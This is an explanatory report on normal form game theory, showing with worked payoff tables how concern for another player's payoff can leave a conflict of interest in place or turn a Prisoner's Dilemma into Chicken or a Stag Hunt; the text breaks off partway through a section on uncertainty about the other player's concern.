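# Why cooperation in normal form games does not always reduce conflict between agents

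## What do cooperation and conflict mean in a normal form game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. Its simplest model is the normal form game, a table with one cell for each combination of actions, showing what every player gets. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists use these tables to study both cooperation and conflict. More cooperation often means less conflict, but not always, because two agents who care about each other and both want a deal can still want different deals.

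*Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a unit of CORE Econ's economics textbook, describes two friends who find a $100 note on an empty street. They will probably share it, since leaving it on the ground or tearing it in a fight would be worse for both. Suppose the friends, Ann and Ben, care about each other enough that each values a dollar for the other as much as half a dollar for themselves. Ann then values a 60–40 split in her favour at 60 + 20 = 80, an even split at 75, and a 40–60 split at 70. Ben ranks the splits in the opposite order, so they disagree about which of any two splits is better even though neither is selfish.

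A social norm may settle the split. If people in their town share lucky finds equally, Ann can propose 50–50 and expect Ben to agree. But "finders, keepers" is also a norm, and it favours Ann if she picked up the note.

### The parts of a game

A normal form game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously, meaning that each decides without knowing what the others have chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two firms planning marketing campaigns. One may commit months before the other, but the game is still simultaneous if neither knows the other's plan when it decides.

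A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff available against a particular action by the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player is making a best response, so neither can gain by changing alone. Players may also use a mixed strategy, choosing their actions at random with fixed probabilities. They then compare average payoffs, weighted by those probabilities.

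An outcome is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes at which neither player can gain without the other losing. An equilibrium can be far from this frontier. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, mutual defection is an equilibrium, but both players would do better if they both cooperated.

### Four standard games

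In each table below, one player picks the row and receives the first number in the cell, and the other picks the column and receives the second.

**Prisoner's Dilemma**

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general form as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone (here 5), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0). Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is the best response either way, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It is also the only one of the four outcomes off the frontier. Talking beforehand does not help selfish players, because each would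 break a promise that nobody can enforce. Political scientists have modelled arms races this way, with both states building up even though both would prefer that neither did.

**Chicken**

| | Yield | Stand firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Stand firm** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

These payoffs come from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems. It uses them to describe two drivers heading straight at each other. Each wants to stand firm if the other yields, and to yield if the other stands firm. The game has two equilibria in pure (unrandomised) actions, and in each, one driver yields and the other stands firm.

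The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver stands firm one time in ten. A driver who yields then loses 1 point one time in ten, an average of −0.1. A driver who stands firm wins 1 point nine times in ten and loses 10 points one time in ten, which also averages −0.1. Neither driver can do better by changing strategy, and they crash in one play out of a hundred even though both reason correctly and want to avoid it.

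**Stag Hunt**

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, but reaching it requires trust. With these payoffs, a hunter should hunt stag only if the chance that the partner will too is at least three in four.

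**Battle of the Sexes**

| | Café | Park |
|---|---|---|
| **Café** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Park** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The traditional name comes from a story about a couple choosing an evening out. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of an online course, has a version about two friends who want to meet in town but cannot communicate. They differ slightly over where to meet: the row player prefers the café and the column player prefers the park. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium and lies on the frontier. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite two times in three. They miss each other in five plays out of nine and average 2/3 of a point each, which is less than either would get by meeting at the place they like less.

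Battle of the Sexes and Chicken are both bargaining problems: games with several equilibria on the Pareto frontier that the agents rank differently.

### Between common interest and opposition

Games range from pure common interest, in which whatever is better for one player is better for the other, to pure conflict, such as tic-tac-toe, in which one player can gain only if the other loses. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls the games in between "mixed motives". It cites a classification of two-player, two-action games by how each player ranks the four outcomes. This yields 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

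All four standard games fall between pure common interest and pure conflict. We can place each one roughly by counting how many of the six pairs of outcomes in its table the players rank in opposite order.

| Game | Pairs ranked oppositely | Pure equilibria | Do the players disagree over which equilibrium is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 1 of 6 | 2 | No |
| Battle of the Sexes | 1 of 6 | 2 | Yes |
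| Chicken | 3 of 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 of 6 | 1 | There is only one |

The count is crude because it ignores stakes, so a crash at −10 counts the same as one at −2, and there are better numerical measures. Still, it helps show that it matters which outcomes the players disagree about, which a single scale from harmony to opposition would hide. Stag Hunt and Battle of the Sexes have the same score, but in Battle of the Sexes the one disagreement is between the two outcomes the players might settle on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the players disagree about nearly everything, but selfish players have no conflict over which equilibrium to play because there is only one. In this version of Chicken, the payoffs add up to zero in every cell except the crash, so the drivers' only common interest is in not crashing.

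*Classification by decomposition* (Böörs, Wängberg and colleagues, 2021) reaches a related view by splitting each symmetric two-by-two game into a common-interest part and a zero-sum part. It argues that the standard games differ because the incentives from the two parts conflict in different ways.

### Two senses of cooperation, two of conflict

People use "cooperation" for an attitude and for a result. The attitude is caring about the other player's payoff. The result is a joint gain, an outcome better for both than what they would otherwise have had. CORE Econ keeps them apart: cooperation there means taking part in a common project for mutual benefit, and altruism is only one of the things that can bring it about, alongside social norms and the prospect of meeting again. Dafoe and colleagues also mean the result, since they define the problem as improving joint welfare and take the agents'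 basic preferences as given. (The label "cooperate" on an action in the Prisoner's Dilemma is just a name for a move. A player can choose it without caring about anyone.)

The Cooperative AI Foundation considers the suggestion that developers could simply design AI agents to be friendly and altruistic, and replies that developers have financial reasons to build agents that are strategic and hard to exploit. This reply concerns whether altruistic agents will exist, not whether such agents would reach joint gains or agree on how to share them.

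"Conflict" is similarly ambiguous. Two agents have a conflict of interest when they rank the available outcomes in opposite order, as Ann and Ben do with the splits of $100. A costly conflict occurs when their play leaves both worse off than some outcome they could have reached, as when the note tears, or when a professor and a student who would both gain from a summer job fail to agree on pay and hours.

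Clifton uses an example from the political scientist Robert Powell to separate cooperation from conflict. Two countries dispute a territory that they cannot divide. Suppose it is worth 100 to each, the first country would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would lower each side's payoff by 20. Fighting is then worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the first country and 40 − 20 = 20 to the second. If both accept the odds, they could instead award the territory by a lottery with the same odds, worth 60 to the first and 40 to the second. Both gain by avoiding war, but each still wants the territory for itself.

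Whether cooperation reduces conflict depends on what "cooperation" and "conflict" mean. Agents who reach a joint gain avoid costly conflict by definition if they get all the way to the Pareto frontier, because no other outcome would be better for both. They still have a conflict of interest, since on the frontier one agent can gain only at the other's expense. Once Ann and Ben have secured the whole $100, for example, the only thing left for them to disagree about is how to divide it.

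Claims about caring are harder to judge. Ann and Ben cared about each other but still ranked the splits in exactly opposite orders, though stronger concern could have removed the opposition. Caring can reduce costly conflict in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where enough concern removes the reason to defect and both players gain. In a game with several equilibria, concern for the other player does not by itself determine which equilibrium the two will play.

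### Is concern for the other already in the table?

Many game theorists would object to the idea of "adding" concern for others to a game. On the standard reading, the numbers in a payoff table represent everything a player cares about, so if Ann cares about Ben, her numbers already reflect it. Adding more concern either counts it twice or changes the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes solutions of this kind as a disguised way of changing the subject.

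The same entry uses a Prisoner's Dilemma between two unselfish saints to show that the theory does not assume selfishness. One saint wants to feed the children of Calcutta, the other the children of Bogotá, and each must nominate a city to an aid agency. The agency gives most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's, and least if each names her own. Whatever the other saint does, each feeds more of the children she is worried about by naming her own city. So both name their own, and both groups of children get less than if each saint had named the other's city.

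The strength of this objection depends on what utility is. On the "revealed preference" view, which goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, an agent's utility is whatever its behaviour consistently tends to bring about, so a theorist can't add concern for others as a separate fact. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, agrees that utilities are all-things-considered evaluations but denies that behaviour can define them. Each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma prefers the outcomes in which the other cooperates, but never chooses between the other's actions, so the player's choices can't reveal that preference. If Hausman is right, it makes sense to ask what went into an evaluation and how it would change if the player cared more.

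We can meet the objection by keeping two tables. The first holds material payoffs, which are what each agent itself receives, in dollars or years of freedom, excluding any concern for the other. The second holds utilities, which the agents act to maximise. Here, an agent's utility is its own material payoff plus a weight times the other's, so concern is counted only once, when we convert the first table into the second. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma above weigh the two material payoffs equally, mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 3 = 6 to each, one-sided defection 5 to each, and mutual defection 2 to each. Cooperating is now the best response to either action. The utility game is one of pure common interest, although the material game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma.

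All of this is consistent with standard theory. *Mutual support in games* describes spouses who each choose the other's favourite music, and notes that both can be treated as maximising their own utility, which happens to be altruistic.

 

Experimenters have to keep the table of material payoffs separate from the table of utilities because they can set only the material payoffs. For example, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied the material payoffs across three experiments with 1,993 participants. Someone who cooperates in such an experiment has not necessarily chosen against their own preferences, because the players' utilities may not form a Prisoner's Dilemma even though the material payoffs do.

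The objection is still partly right. Once the second table is complete, nobody can appeal to the players' kindness again to rescue them from a bad equilibrium. Kindness in the first step also doesn't guarantee a harmless game in the second. Tilley, in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, accepts that altruists can face a Prisoner's Dilemma and that altruism as such is therefore not a sure remedy, but he describes one kind of altruism that does prevent the dilemma.

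## Why do agents who care about each other still want the larger share?

Ann and Ben each valued a dollar for the other at half a dollar for themselves, and they still ranked the splits of the $100 in opposite orders. Some algebra shows how far this generalises. Write x₁ and x₂ for the two agents' material payoffs, u₁ and u₂ for their utilities, and α for the concern weight. Then

u₁ = x₁ + αx₂ and u₂ = x₂ + αx₁.

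*Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine, 2017) traces weights of this kind back to the 1880s. Its model lets the two players have different weights, including negative ones for spite. In this report, both agents have the same non-negative weight unless stated otherwise.

### Dividing a fixed total

If the two payoffs always add up to 1, then x₂ = 1 − x₁, and the first agent's utility becomes

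u₁ = x₁ + α(1 − x₁) = α + (1 − α)x₁.

The first term is the same for every split, while the second rises with x₁ as long as α is below 1. So even an agent with α = 0.99 ranks the splits exactly as a selfish agent does, and would take everything if it could choose alone.

Caring about Ben does weaken Ann's preference for a larger share, since moving a dollar from him to her is worth only 1 − α to her. She will therefore give up less to get a better split. Suppose Ann could get $20 more out of Ben by spending the afternoon arguing, and only her own afternoon is at stake. If she is selfish, she will argue as long as the afternoon is worth less than $20 to her. With α = 1/2 the limit is $10, and with α = 0.9 it is $2. She may well stop pressing for more, although she still wants the same split.

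Powers and colleagues subtract one agent's utility from the other's and get u₁ − u₂ = (1 − α)(x₁ − x₂). The gap shrinks as α rises, but as long as α is below 1, the agent with the larger payoff still has the higher utility. They conclude that altruism can reduce payoff inequality, but this is true only of inequality in utility. If Ann takes the whole $100 and α = 0.9, her utility is 100 and Ben's is 90, but Ben still has no money.

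### When one agent gains more than the other loses

Most games don't have a fixed total. Suppose one agent gains g and the other loses l when they move from one frontier outcome to another. The gainer's utility changes by g − αl, so the gainer favours the move if α is below g/l. The loser's utility changes by αg − l, so the loser opposes it if α is below l/g. For weights up to 1, the two disagree exactly when α is below both ratios. With a fixed total, g equals l, so both ratios are 1 and the agents disagree at any weight below 1. The same is true in the Battle of the Sexes above, where switching from the park to the café means one friend gains a point and the other loses a point.

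If the payoffs are instead (4, 1) for meeting at the café and (2, 2) for meeting at the park, choosing the café gives the row player 2 more and the column player 1 less. The ratios are 1/2 and 2, so disagreement should end at α = 1/2.

| α | Row player's utility: café, park | Column player's utility: café, park | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 2 | 1, 2 | Yes |
| 1/4 | 4.25, 2.5 | 2, 2.5 | Yes |
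| 1/2 | 4.5, 3 | 3, 3 | Column player is indifferent |
| 3/4 | 4.75, 3.5 | 4, 3.5 | No, both prefer the café |

The column player comes to prefer the café, despite receiving 1 instead of 2 if they meet there. The row player prefers the café at any weight from 0 to 1, so a kinder row player would not have ended the disagreement. Meeting at the park also remains an equilibrium at α = 3/4, though both players now prefer the café.

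The test only works if g and l are in the same unit, which is easy with dollars. If the numbers stand for wellbeing, someone has to judge how one person's loss compares with another's gain, and the test's result depends on that judgement. For example, doubling all the column player's numbers in this game would make l equal to g and move the threshold from 1/2 to 1.

### Favourite splits on a curved frontier

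With a constant weight on dollars, Ann would keep all $100 even at α = 0.99, and at α = 1 she wouldn't mind who got it. Real generosity is usually more gradual. CORE Econ's *Social preferences* describes Zoë, a student who wins £200 in a lottery and can share it with her flatmate Yvonne. If each had £120, Zoë would give up only £4 of her own to give Yvonne another £10, which amounts to a weight of 0.4. With the £200 prize, she keeps £140 and gives away £60, because she values Yvonne's pounds more when Yvonne has few.

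The linear model can reproduce this pattern if the material payoff measures what money does for its owner, with each extra dollar doing a little less. For illustration, let a share m of the prize be worth √m to whoever gets it. The frontier is then a quarter circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1, instead of a straight line. Ann's favourite split maximises √m + α√(1 − m). At the best point the last bit of money does as much for her utility in her own hands as in Ben's, which requires √(1 − m) = α√m, so m = 1/(1 + α²). For the $100 note, with Ann's share first, this gives:

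| α | Ann's favourite | Ben's favourite | Dollars still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100–0 | 0–100 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 80–20 | 20–80 | 60 |
| 3/4 | 64–36 | 36–64 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 55–45 | 45–55 | about 10 |
| 1 | 50–50 | 50–50 | 0 |

At α = 1/2, both friends prefer 80–20 to 90–10. But within the range from 80–20 to 20–80, each still wants a larger share. As their concern for each other (α) increases, their preferred splits get closer, but they are the same only at α = 1.

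Pollak (2022), in *Family Bargaining with Altruism*, proves a more general version for a husband and wife dividing a fixed sum. Altruism removes some of the lopsided splits from the Pareto frontier and never adds new ones, whatever the shape of the spouses' (curved) preferences. If only one spouse is altruistic, it removes only the splits that give that spouse the most. Suppose the husband is selfish and the wife's favourite split is 70 for her and 30 for him. The frontier then runs from 70–30 to 0–100, excluding only the splits that give her more than 70.

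Pollak suggests that this may be why wives in nineteenth-century England and the United States, who had few legal rights, did better than models of selfish bargaining would predict. This history motivates the model but doesn't test it, and social norms could have had a similar effect. The result also depends on the curvature, because every split stays on the frontier if each agent puts a constant weight below 1 on the other's dollars.

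### Equal weight, and more than equal

At α = 1 both agents maximise the same thing, x₁ + x₂, so they never disagree about which of two outcomes is better. If the material payoffs are dollars with a fixed total, they are indifferent between all splits and have no reason to pick 50–50 over 90–10. They can still fail to coordinate. In the original Battle of the Sexes, meeting at either place is worth 3 to each friend when α = 1, but each still has to guess where the other is going.

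Pollak calls it "super altruism" when two spouses have the same favourite split. That split need not be equal. If the wife would keep 70 and the husband would give her 70, they agree completely on 70–30. Pollak calls this case a razor's edge because a small change in either spouse's preferences would make their favourite splits differ again.

1 − α is negative when α is above 1, so each agent wants the other to have more. With α = 1.5, Ann values a 60–40 split in her favour at 60 + 60 = 120 and a 40–60 split at 40 + 90 = 130. Ben values the first split at 130 and the second at 120, so they have a conflict of interest again, because each wants the other to take the larger share. When the total varies, agents disagree in this way if α is greater than both l/g and g/l. In the game with (4, 1) and (2, 2), this happens when α is above 2, and the row player then argues for the park and the column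 player for the café.

Pollak calls this "excessive altruism", a term from the economist Gary Becker, and gives the example of O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi", in which a wife sells her hair to buy a chain for her husband's watch while he sells the watch to buy combs for her hair. Pollak thinks the case has little practical importance, but it does show that disagreement falls to zero as concern rises to α = 1, then returns as concern rises further.

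### Caring about the other's utility

So far each agent has cared about what the other receives. One might think that real concern is for how well the other's life goes overall, including the pleasure the other takes in one's own good fortune. Let β be the weight on the other's utility:

u₁ = x₁ + βu₂ and u₂ = x₂ + βu₁.

Ann is now happier because Ben is happy, and Ben is happier because Ann is happier, and so on. *Taking into account another's preferences*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, compares this to reflections in a pair of mirrors. To add up the reflections, substitute the second equation into the first, which gives u₁ = x₁ + βx₂ + β²u₁, and then solve:

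u₁ = (x₁ + βx₂)/(1 − β²).

The denominator is a positive constant when β is below 1, so dividing by it rescales Ann's utilities without changing how she ranks the outcomes. Her ranking is the same as in the simpler model with α = β. At β = 1/2, for example, she values the 60–40, 50–50 and 40–60 splits at about 107, 100 and 93, instead of 80, 75 and 70. The difference between the friends' utilities changes from (1 − β)(x₁ − x₂) to (x₁ − x₂)/(1 + β), even though each friend's ranking stays the same. This is another reason not to measure how much they disagree by the gap between their utilities.

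β must be below 1, since at β = 1 the formula divides by zero. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, work through β = 2, which gives u₁ = −(x₁ + 2x₂)/3. Taken literally, this means both agents would be worse off whenever either received more, even though each likes its own payoff and the other's happiness. They quote the economist David Pearce's explanation that if x₁ falls by 1, u₁ falls by 1, then u₂ falls by 2, then u₁ falls by another 4, and so on without ever settling. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studies more generally when utilities that depend on each other give each person a unique ranking of allocations. So when two agents put equal weight on each other's utility and the solution is stable, each still wants the larger share of a fixed total.

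Ray and Vohra also prove that every equilibrium lies on the Pareto frontier in games where other players' actions affect a player only through those players' utilities, provided that the utilities are continuous and settle at unique values. The result rules out costly conflict in equilibrium, but the players' interests can still conflict. The theorem also doesn't cover games like Battle of the Sexes, where each friend's material payoff depends directly on which place the other chooses.

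### Inequality aversion

Concern for others can also take the form of a dislike of unequal outcomes, which economists call inequality aversion. A simple formula subtracts a penalty k for each unit of the gap between the two payoffs:

u₁ = x₁ − k|x₁ − x₂|.

Suppose Ann already has half of the $100. Giving her another dollar takes one from Ben, so it widens the gap between them by $2 and changes her utility by 1 − 2k. If k is above 1/2, she would rather stop at 50–50. If Ben feels the same way, they agree on the split, even if neither values the other's dollars as much as their own. If k is below 1/2, each still wants the whole $100.

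Disliking inequality aligns their preferences only if an equal split is available. With k = 0.6, Ann values 60–40 at 48, 50–50 at 50 and 40–60 at 28. Ben also likes 50–50 best, but if they had to choose between 60–40 and 40–60, each would again prefer the larger share. In the original Battle of the Sexes, the gap is one point at both meeting places, so the penalty is the same at both and the friends still disagree, however much they dislike inequality.

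When the gap between the players' payoffs differs across outcomes, inequality aversion and altruism can lead players to prefer different outcomes. In the game with (4, 1) and (2, 2), enough altruism led both players to prefer the café, which has the larger total. An inequality-averse row player values the café at 4 − 3k and the park at 2, so they prefer the park once k is above 2/3. An inequality-averse column player prefers the park at any k. If the row player is strongly inequality-averse and the column player is strongly altruistic, each will argue for the place that is materially better for the other. CORE Econ similarly notes that, in bargaining, a preference for fairness and a wish to reciprocate can push the same person towards different outcomes.

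The agents also need to measure equality in the same way. Suppose Ann picked up the note and believes in "finders, keepers", so she thinks the fair split is 100–0, while Ben thinks it is 50–50. Each subtracts 2k from their utility for every dollar by which the split differs from the one they consider fair (with a 50–50 standard, this is the same penalty as before). Between 50–50 and 100–0, moving a dollar to Ann raises her utility by 1 + 2k and lowers Ben's by the same amount, compared with 1 if both were selfish. They agree that Ann should get at least half, but they care more about who gets each remaining dollar than they would if they cared only about money.

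*Fairness motivation in bargaining* (Birkeland and Tungodden, 2013) shows that two strongly fairness-motivated people with different views of a fair division may fail to agree at all. The formula here gives the same result. If k = 1.2, and Ann and Ben get nothing and have a utility of zero when they can't agree, Ann would rather have no deal than accept less than about $71, and Ben would rather have no deal than accept less than about $35. These minimums add up to about $106, which is more than the $100 available. An earlier discussion paper, also titled *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, contrasts this with the standard model, in which purely selfish bargainers always reach an agreement.

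## How can caring about the other player start a contest over who gives way?

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish players both defect and two who care enough about each other both cooperate, so neither pair disputes which equilibrium to play. But for many payoff values, at some levels of concern between these two, each player wants to cooperate only if the other defects. Each then hopes the other will be the one to cooperate, which is the same contest as in Chicken.

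### The two thresholds

Suppose Ann expects Ben to defect. If she cooperates instead of defecting too, her material payoff falls from P to S and his rises from P to T. She loses P − S, and she values his gain at α(T − P). Cooperating is therefore her best reply to defection once

α ≥ (P − S)/(T − P).

Now suppose she expects Ben to cooperate. If she cooperates too, she gets R instead of T and he gets R instead of S. Cooperating is her best reply to cooperation once

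α ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

If the payoffs T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0 (the order used below), cooperating with a defector lowers Ann's payoff by 1 and raises Ben's by 4, so the threshold is 1/4. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers her payoff by 2 and raises his by 3, so the threshold is 2/3.

| Ann's α | If she expects Ben to defect | If she expects Ben to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Defect | Defect |
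| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | Cooperate | Defect |
| Above 2/3 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

If the weight each player puts on the other's payoff is between 1/4 and 2/3, each wants to do the opposite of what the other does. The material payoffs still form a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the players' utilities form a game of Chicken, where cooperating means yielding and defecting means standing firm.

Powers and colleagues derive the upper threshold, as do Alger and Weibull (2017) in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*. That threshold is enough to show when mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, which is what both calculate. But selfish play breaks down at a lower threshold, 1/4, where defection stops being the best reply to every move the other player can make.

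The biologist Marshall, in *On the Suitability of the 2 x 2 Games*, finds both thresholds in a model of evolution among relatives, where genetic relatedness replaces α. Each threshold is a ratio of cost to benefit. Hamilton's rule also uses such a ratio, and predicts that natural selection favours helping a relative when the ratio is less than the relatedness.

### The contest at α = 1/2

If Ann and Ben both have α = 1/2, their utilities are:

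| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

The two pure equilibria are the unequal outcomes, in which one player defects and receives a material payoff of 5 while the other cooperates and receives nothing. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could get 5 instead of 4.5 by defecting, and mutual defection is not an equilibrium because either could get 2.5 instead of 1.5 by cooperating. Ann prefers the equilibrium in which she defects (5 against 2.5), and Ben prefers the one in which he does.

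The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player cooperates with probability 2/3. If Ben cooperates with probability p, Ann averages 4.5p + 2.5(1 − p) from cooperating and 5p + 1.5(1 − p) from defecting, and these are equal at p = 2/3. In this equilibrium, both cooperate in 4/9 of plays, only one gives way in another 4/9, and both defect in the remaining 1/9. Each player's average utility is about 3.83.

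Caring about each other has therefore created a disagreement over which equilibrium to play, although by other measures the players are better off than if they were selfish. Their material payoffs add up to 5 in either unequal equilibrium and to about 5.1 on average in the mixed one, compared with 2 under mutual defection. They also rank only three of the six pairs of outcomes in opposite order, down from five. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) similarly classes Chicken as only a weak social dilemma, because some cooperation survives in equilibrium. That is a fair description of the total payoff, but the player who gives way gets a material payoff of 0, whereas two selfish players would get 1 each.

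Cheon (2003), in *Altruistic Duality in Evolutionary Game Theory*, studies a population whose members meet in random pairs, and finds that the mixed equilibrium exists only between the two thresholds. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player cooperates with probability (4α − 1)/(1 + α), which gives:

| α | Chance that each cooperates | Chance that both defect | Average material payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
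| 1/4 | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 56% | 1.69 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 11% | 2.56 |
| 0.6 | 88% | 2% | 2.86 |
| 2/3 | 100% | 0% | 3.00 |

If the players' concern for each other is just above the lower threshold and they randomise in this way, they both defect nearly every time, so their concern achieves almost nothing. They would do much better to settle on one of the unequal equilibria.

Whether the players can settle who gives way depends on whether something distinguishes them. In Marshall's model, animals can respond to what happened in their last encounter, so one that defected against a cooperator is in a different role from the cooperator. With these payoffs and relatedness between the thresholds, selection tends to produce cooperation in one role and defection in the other. The exploited animal may keep cooperating while the other keeps defecting, or the two may swap places.

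In some Prisoner's Dilemmas, even equal concern doesn't lead to mutual cooperation. Cheon uses an example equivalent to payoffs of 5, 1, 0 and −2, where the upper threshold is 4/3. At α = 1, each player values mutual cooperation at 2 and either outcome where only one player defects at 3. They no longer disagree about who should defect, but they still have to ensure that exactly one does. This happens whenever T + S exceeds 2R, so that exploitation produces a larger total than mutual cooperation. Many definitions of the Prisoner's Dilemma exclude such payoffs for this reason.

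### Commitment against a caring opponent

Suppose Ann can commit to defecting, and Ben sees this before he chooses. If α = 1/2, Ben gets 2.5 from cooperating and 1.5 from defecting, so he gives way. If he were selfish, he would get 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so he would defect, as he would have without her commitment. Committing therefore gets Ann a material payoff of 5 if Ben cares about her, but only 1 if he is selfish.

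Whether Ann exploits Ben depends on how much each cares about the other. Ben gives way if his α is above 1/4, while Ann prefers exploiting him to mutual cooperation only if her own α is below 2/3. If both have α = 3/4, Ben would still give way, but Ann would get 5 from defecting against him and 5.25 from cooperating with him, so she would rather cooperate even though she could exploit him.

At α = 1/2, both players would like to be the first to commit to defecting. If both commit before seeing what the other has done, the contest ends in conflict. They are stuck with mutual defection and get 1.5 each, even though each would have given way if the other had committed first.

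Alger and Weibull describe a familiar example, from earlier work by Lindbeck and Weibull. People who expect their relatives to support them in old age may save too little. Once the money is gone, a caring relative would rather help than watch them go without, so spending it works as a commitment. If everyone could commit in advance not to help, they would all save properly and be better off. (A threat is different, because it depends on what the other does, and it raises separate problems in bargaining.)

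### When one player cares more

The thresholds apply to each player separately, so we can work out what happens when Ann and Ben have different weights. A player "gives way" by cooperating while the other defects.

| | Ben below 1/4 | Ben between 1/4 and 2/3 | Ben above 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann below 1/4** | Both defect | Ben gives way | Ben gives way |
| **Ann between 1/4 and 2/3** | Ann gives way | Contest | Ben gives way |
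| **Ann above 2/3** | Ann gives way | Ann gives way | Both cooperate |

Suppose Ann is selfish and Ben has α = 1/2. Ann defects whatever Ben does, and Ben's best reply is to cooperate, so the only equilibrium gives her a material payoff of 5 and him 0. There is no contest, because Ben has no way to make her yield. If he committed to defecting, she would still defect, and his utility would fall from 2.5 to 1.5. Raising his α to 1 wouldn't increase his material payoff, but lowering it below 1/4 would, because he would then defect and get 1.

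This can happen even if Ann isn't selfish. If her α is 1/2 and Ben's is 0.9, Ben cooperates whatever Ann does, and Ann defects because she values that outcome at 5 and mutual cooperation at 4.5. Whenever the two players fall in different ranges, the one who cares more gets 0 and the other gets 5. A contest requires both players to care a moderate amount.

### When concern leads to a Stag Hunt instead

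The contest depends on the order of the two thresholds. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, cooperating with a defector costs 2 and gives the other player 2, so that threshold is 1. Cooperating with a cooperator costs 1 and gives the other 3, so that threshold is 1/3. Between 1/3 and 1, each player wants to do the same as the other. At α = 1/2 the utilities are:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
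| **Ann cooperates** | 4.5, 4.5 | 2, 4 |
| **Ann defects** | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |

This is a Stag Hunt, so the players have no dispute over shares, but they still need to trust each other. Cooperating is worth the risk only if the other player is at least 2/3 likely to cooperate. Commitment now helps both players. If Ann commits to cooperating, Ben gets 4.5 by cooperating too and 4 by exploiting her, so he cooperates.

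Moderate concern for the other player produces Chicken or a Stag Hunt, depending on whether defecting gains more against a cooperator, T − R, or against a defector, P − S. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, calls these gains greed and fear. If greed is larger, as with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the result is Chicken. If fear is larger, it is a Stag Hunt. If they are equal, as with 6, 4, 2 and 0, both thresholds are 1/2, so there is no range between them and players switch directly from always defecting to always cooperating as their concern rises.

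Hashidate reports an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini that raised R while keeping T at 7, P at 2 and S at 1. Adding the two thresholds to their results shows how the range for a contest shrinks:

| R | Range of α that gives Chicken | Players who cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/5 to 2 | 23% |
| 4 | 1/5 to 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 1/5 to 1/2 | 51% |
| 6 | None | 60% |

Cooperation rose as the range shrank. This is only weak evidence for the model, because a higher R makes mutual cooperation more attractive under almost any theory. The rates also don't show whether people cooperated because they expected the other player to cooperate or because they expected the other player to defect.

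The form of concern also matters. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) proposes that learning agents maximise the logarithm of their own payoff plus α times the logarithm of the other's. Doubling a small payoff then counts as much as doubling a large one, which penalises lopsided outcomes. Logarithms require positive payoffs, so we add 1 to each of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperating then becomes the best reply to cooperation at α = log(6/4)/log(4/1), or about 0.29, and the best reply to defection at α = log(2/1)/log(6/2), or about 0.63. The order of the two thresholds has reversed, so moderate concern now leads to a Stag Hunt instead of a contest over who gives way.

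However, this depends on where zero is on the payoff scale. If we add 4 to each payoff instead of 1, the thresholds are about 0.45 and 0.38, and the game is Chicken again between them. With the linear weights used elsewhere in this section, adding a constant doesn't change the thresholds, because they depend only on differences between payoffs.

### Not knowing how much the other cares

So far each player has known the other's α. Hashidate also considers players who know only their own. Let q be the chance that Ann gives to Ben cooperating. She compares the expected cost of cooperating with the expected benefit to him, and cooperates if

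α ≥ [q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)] / [q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P)].

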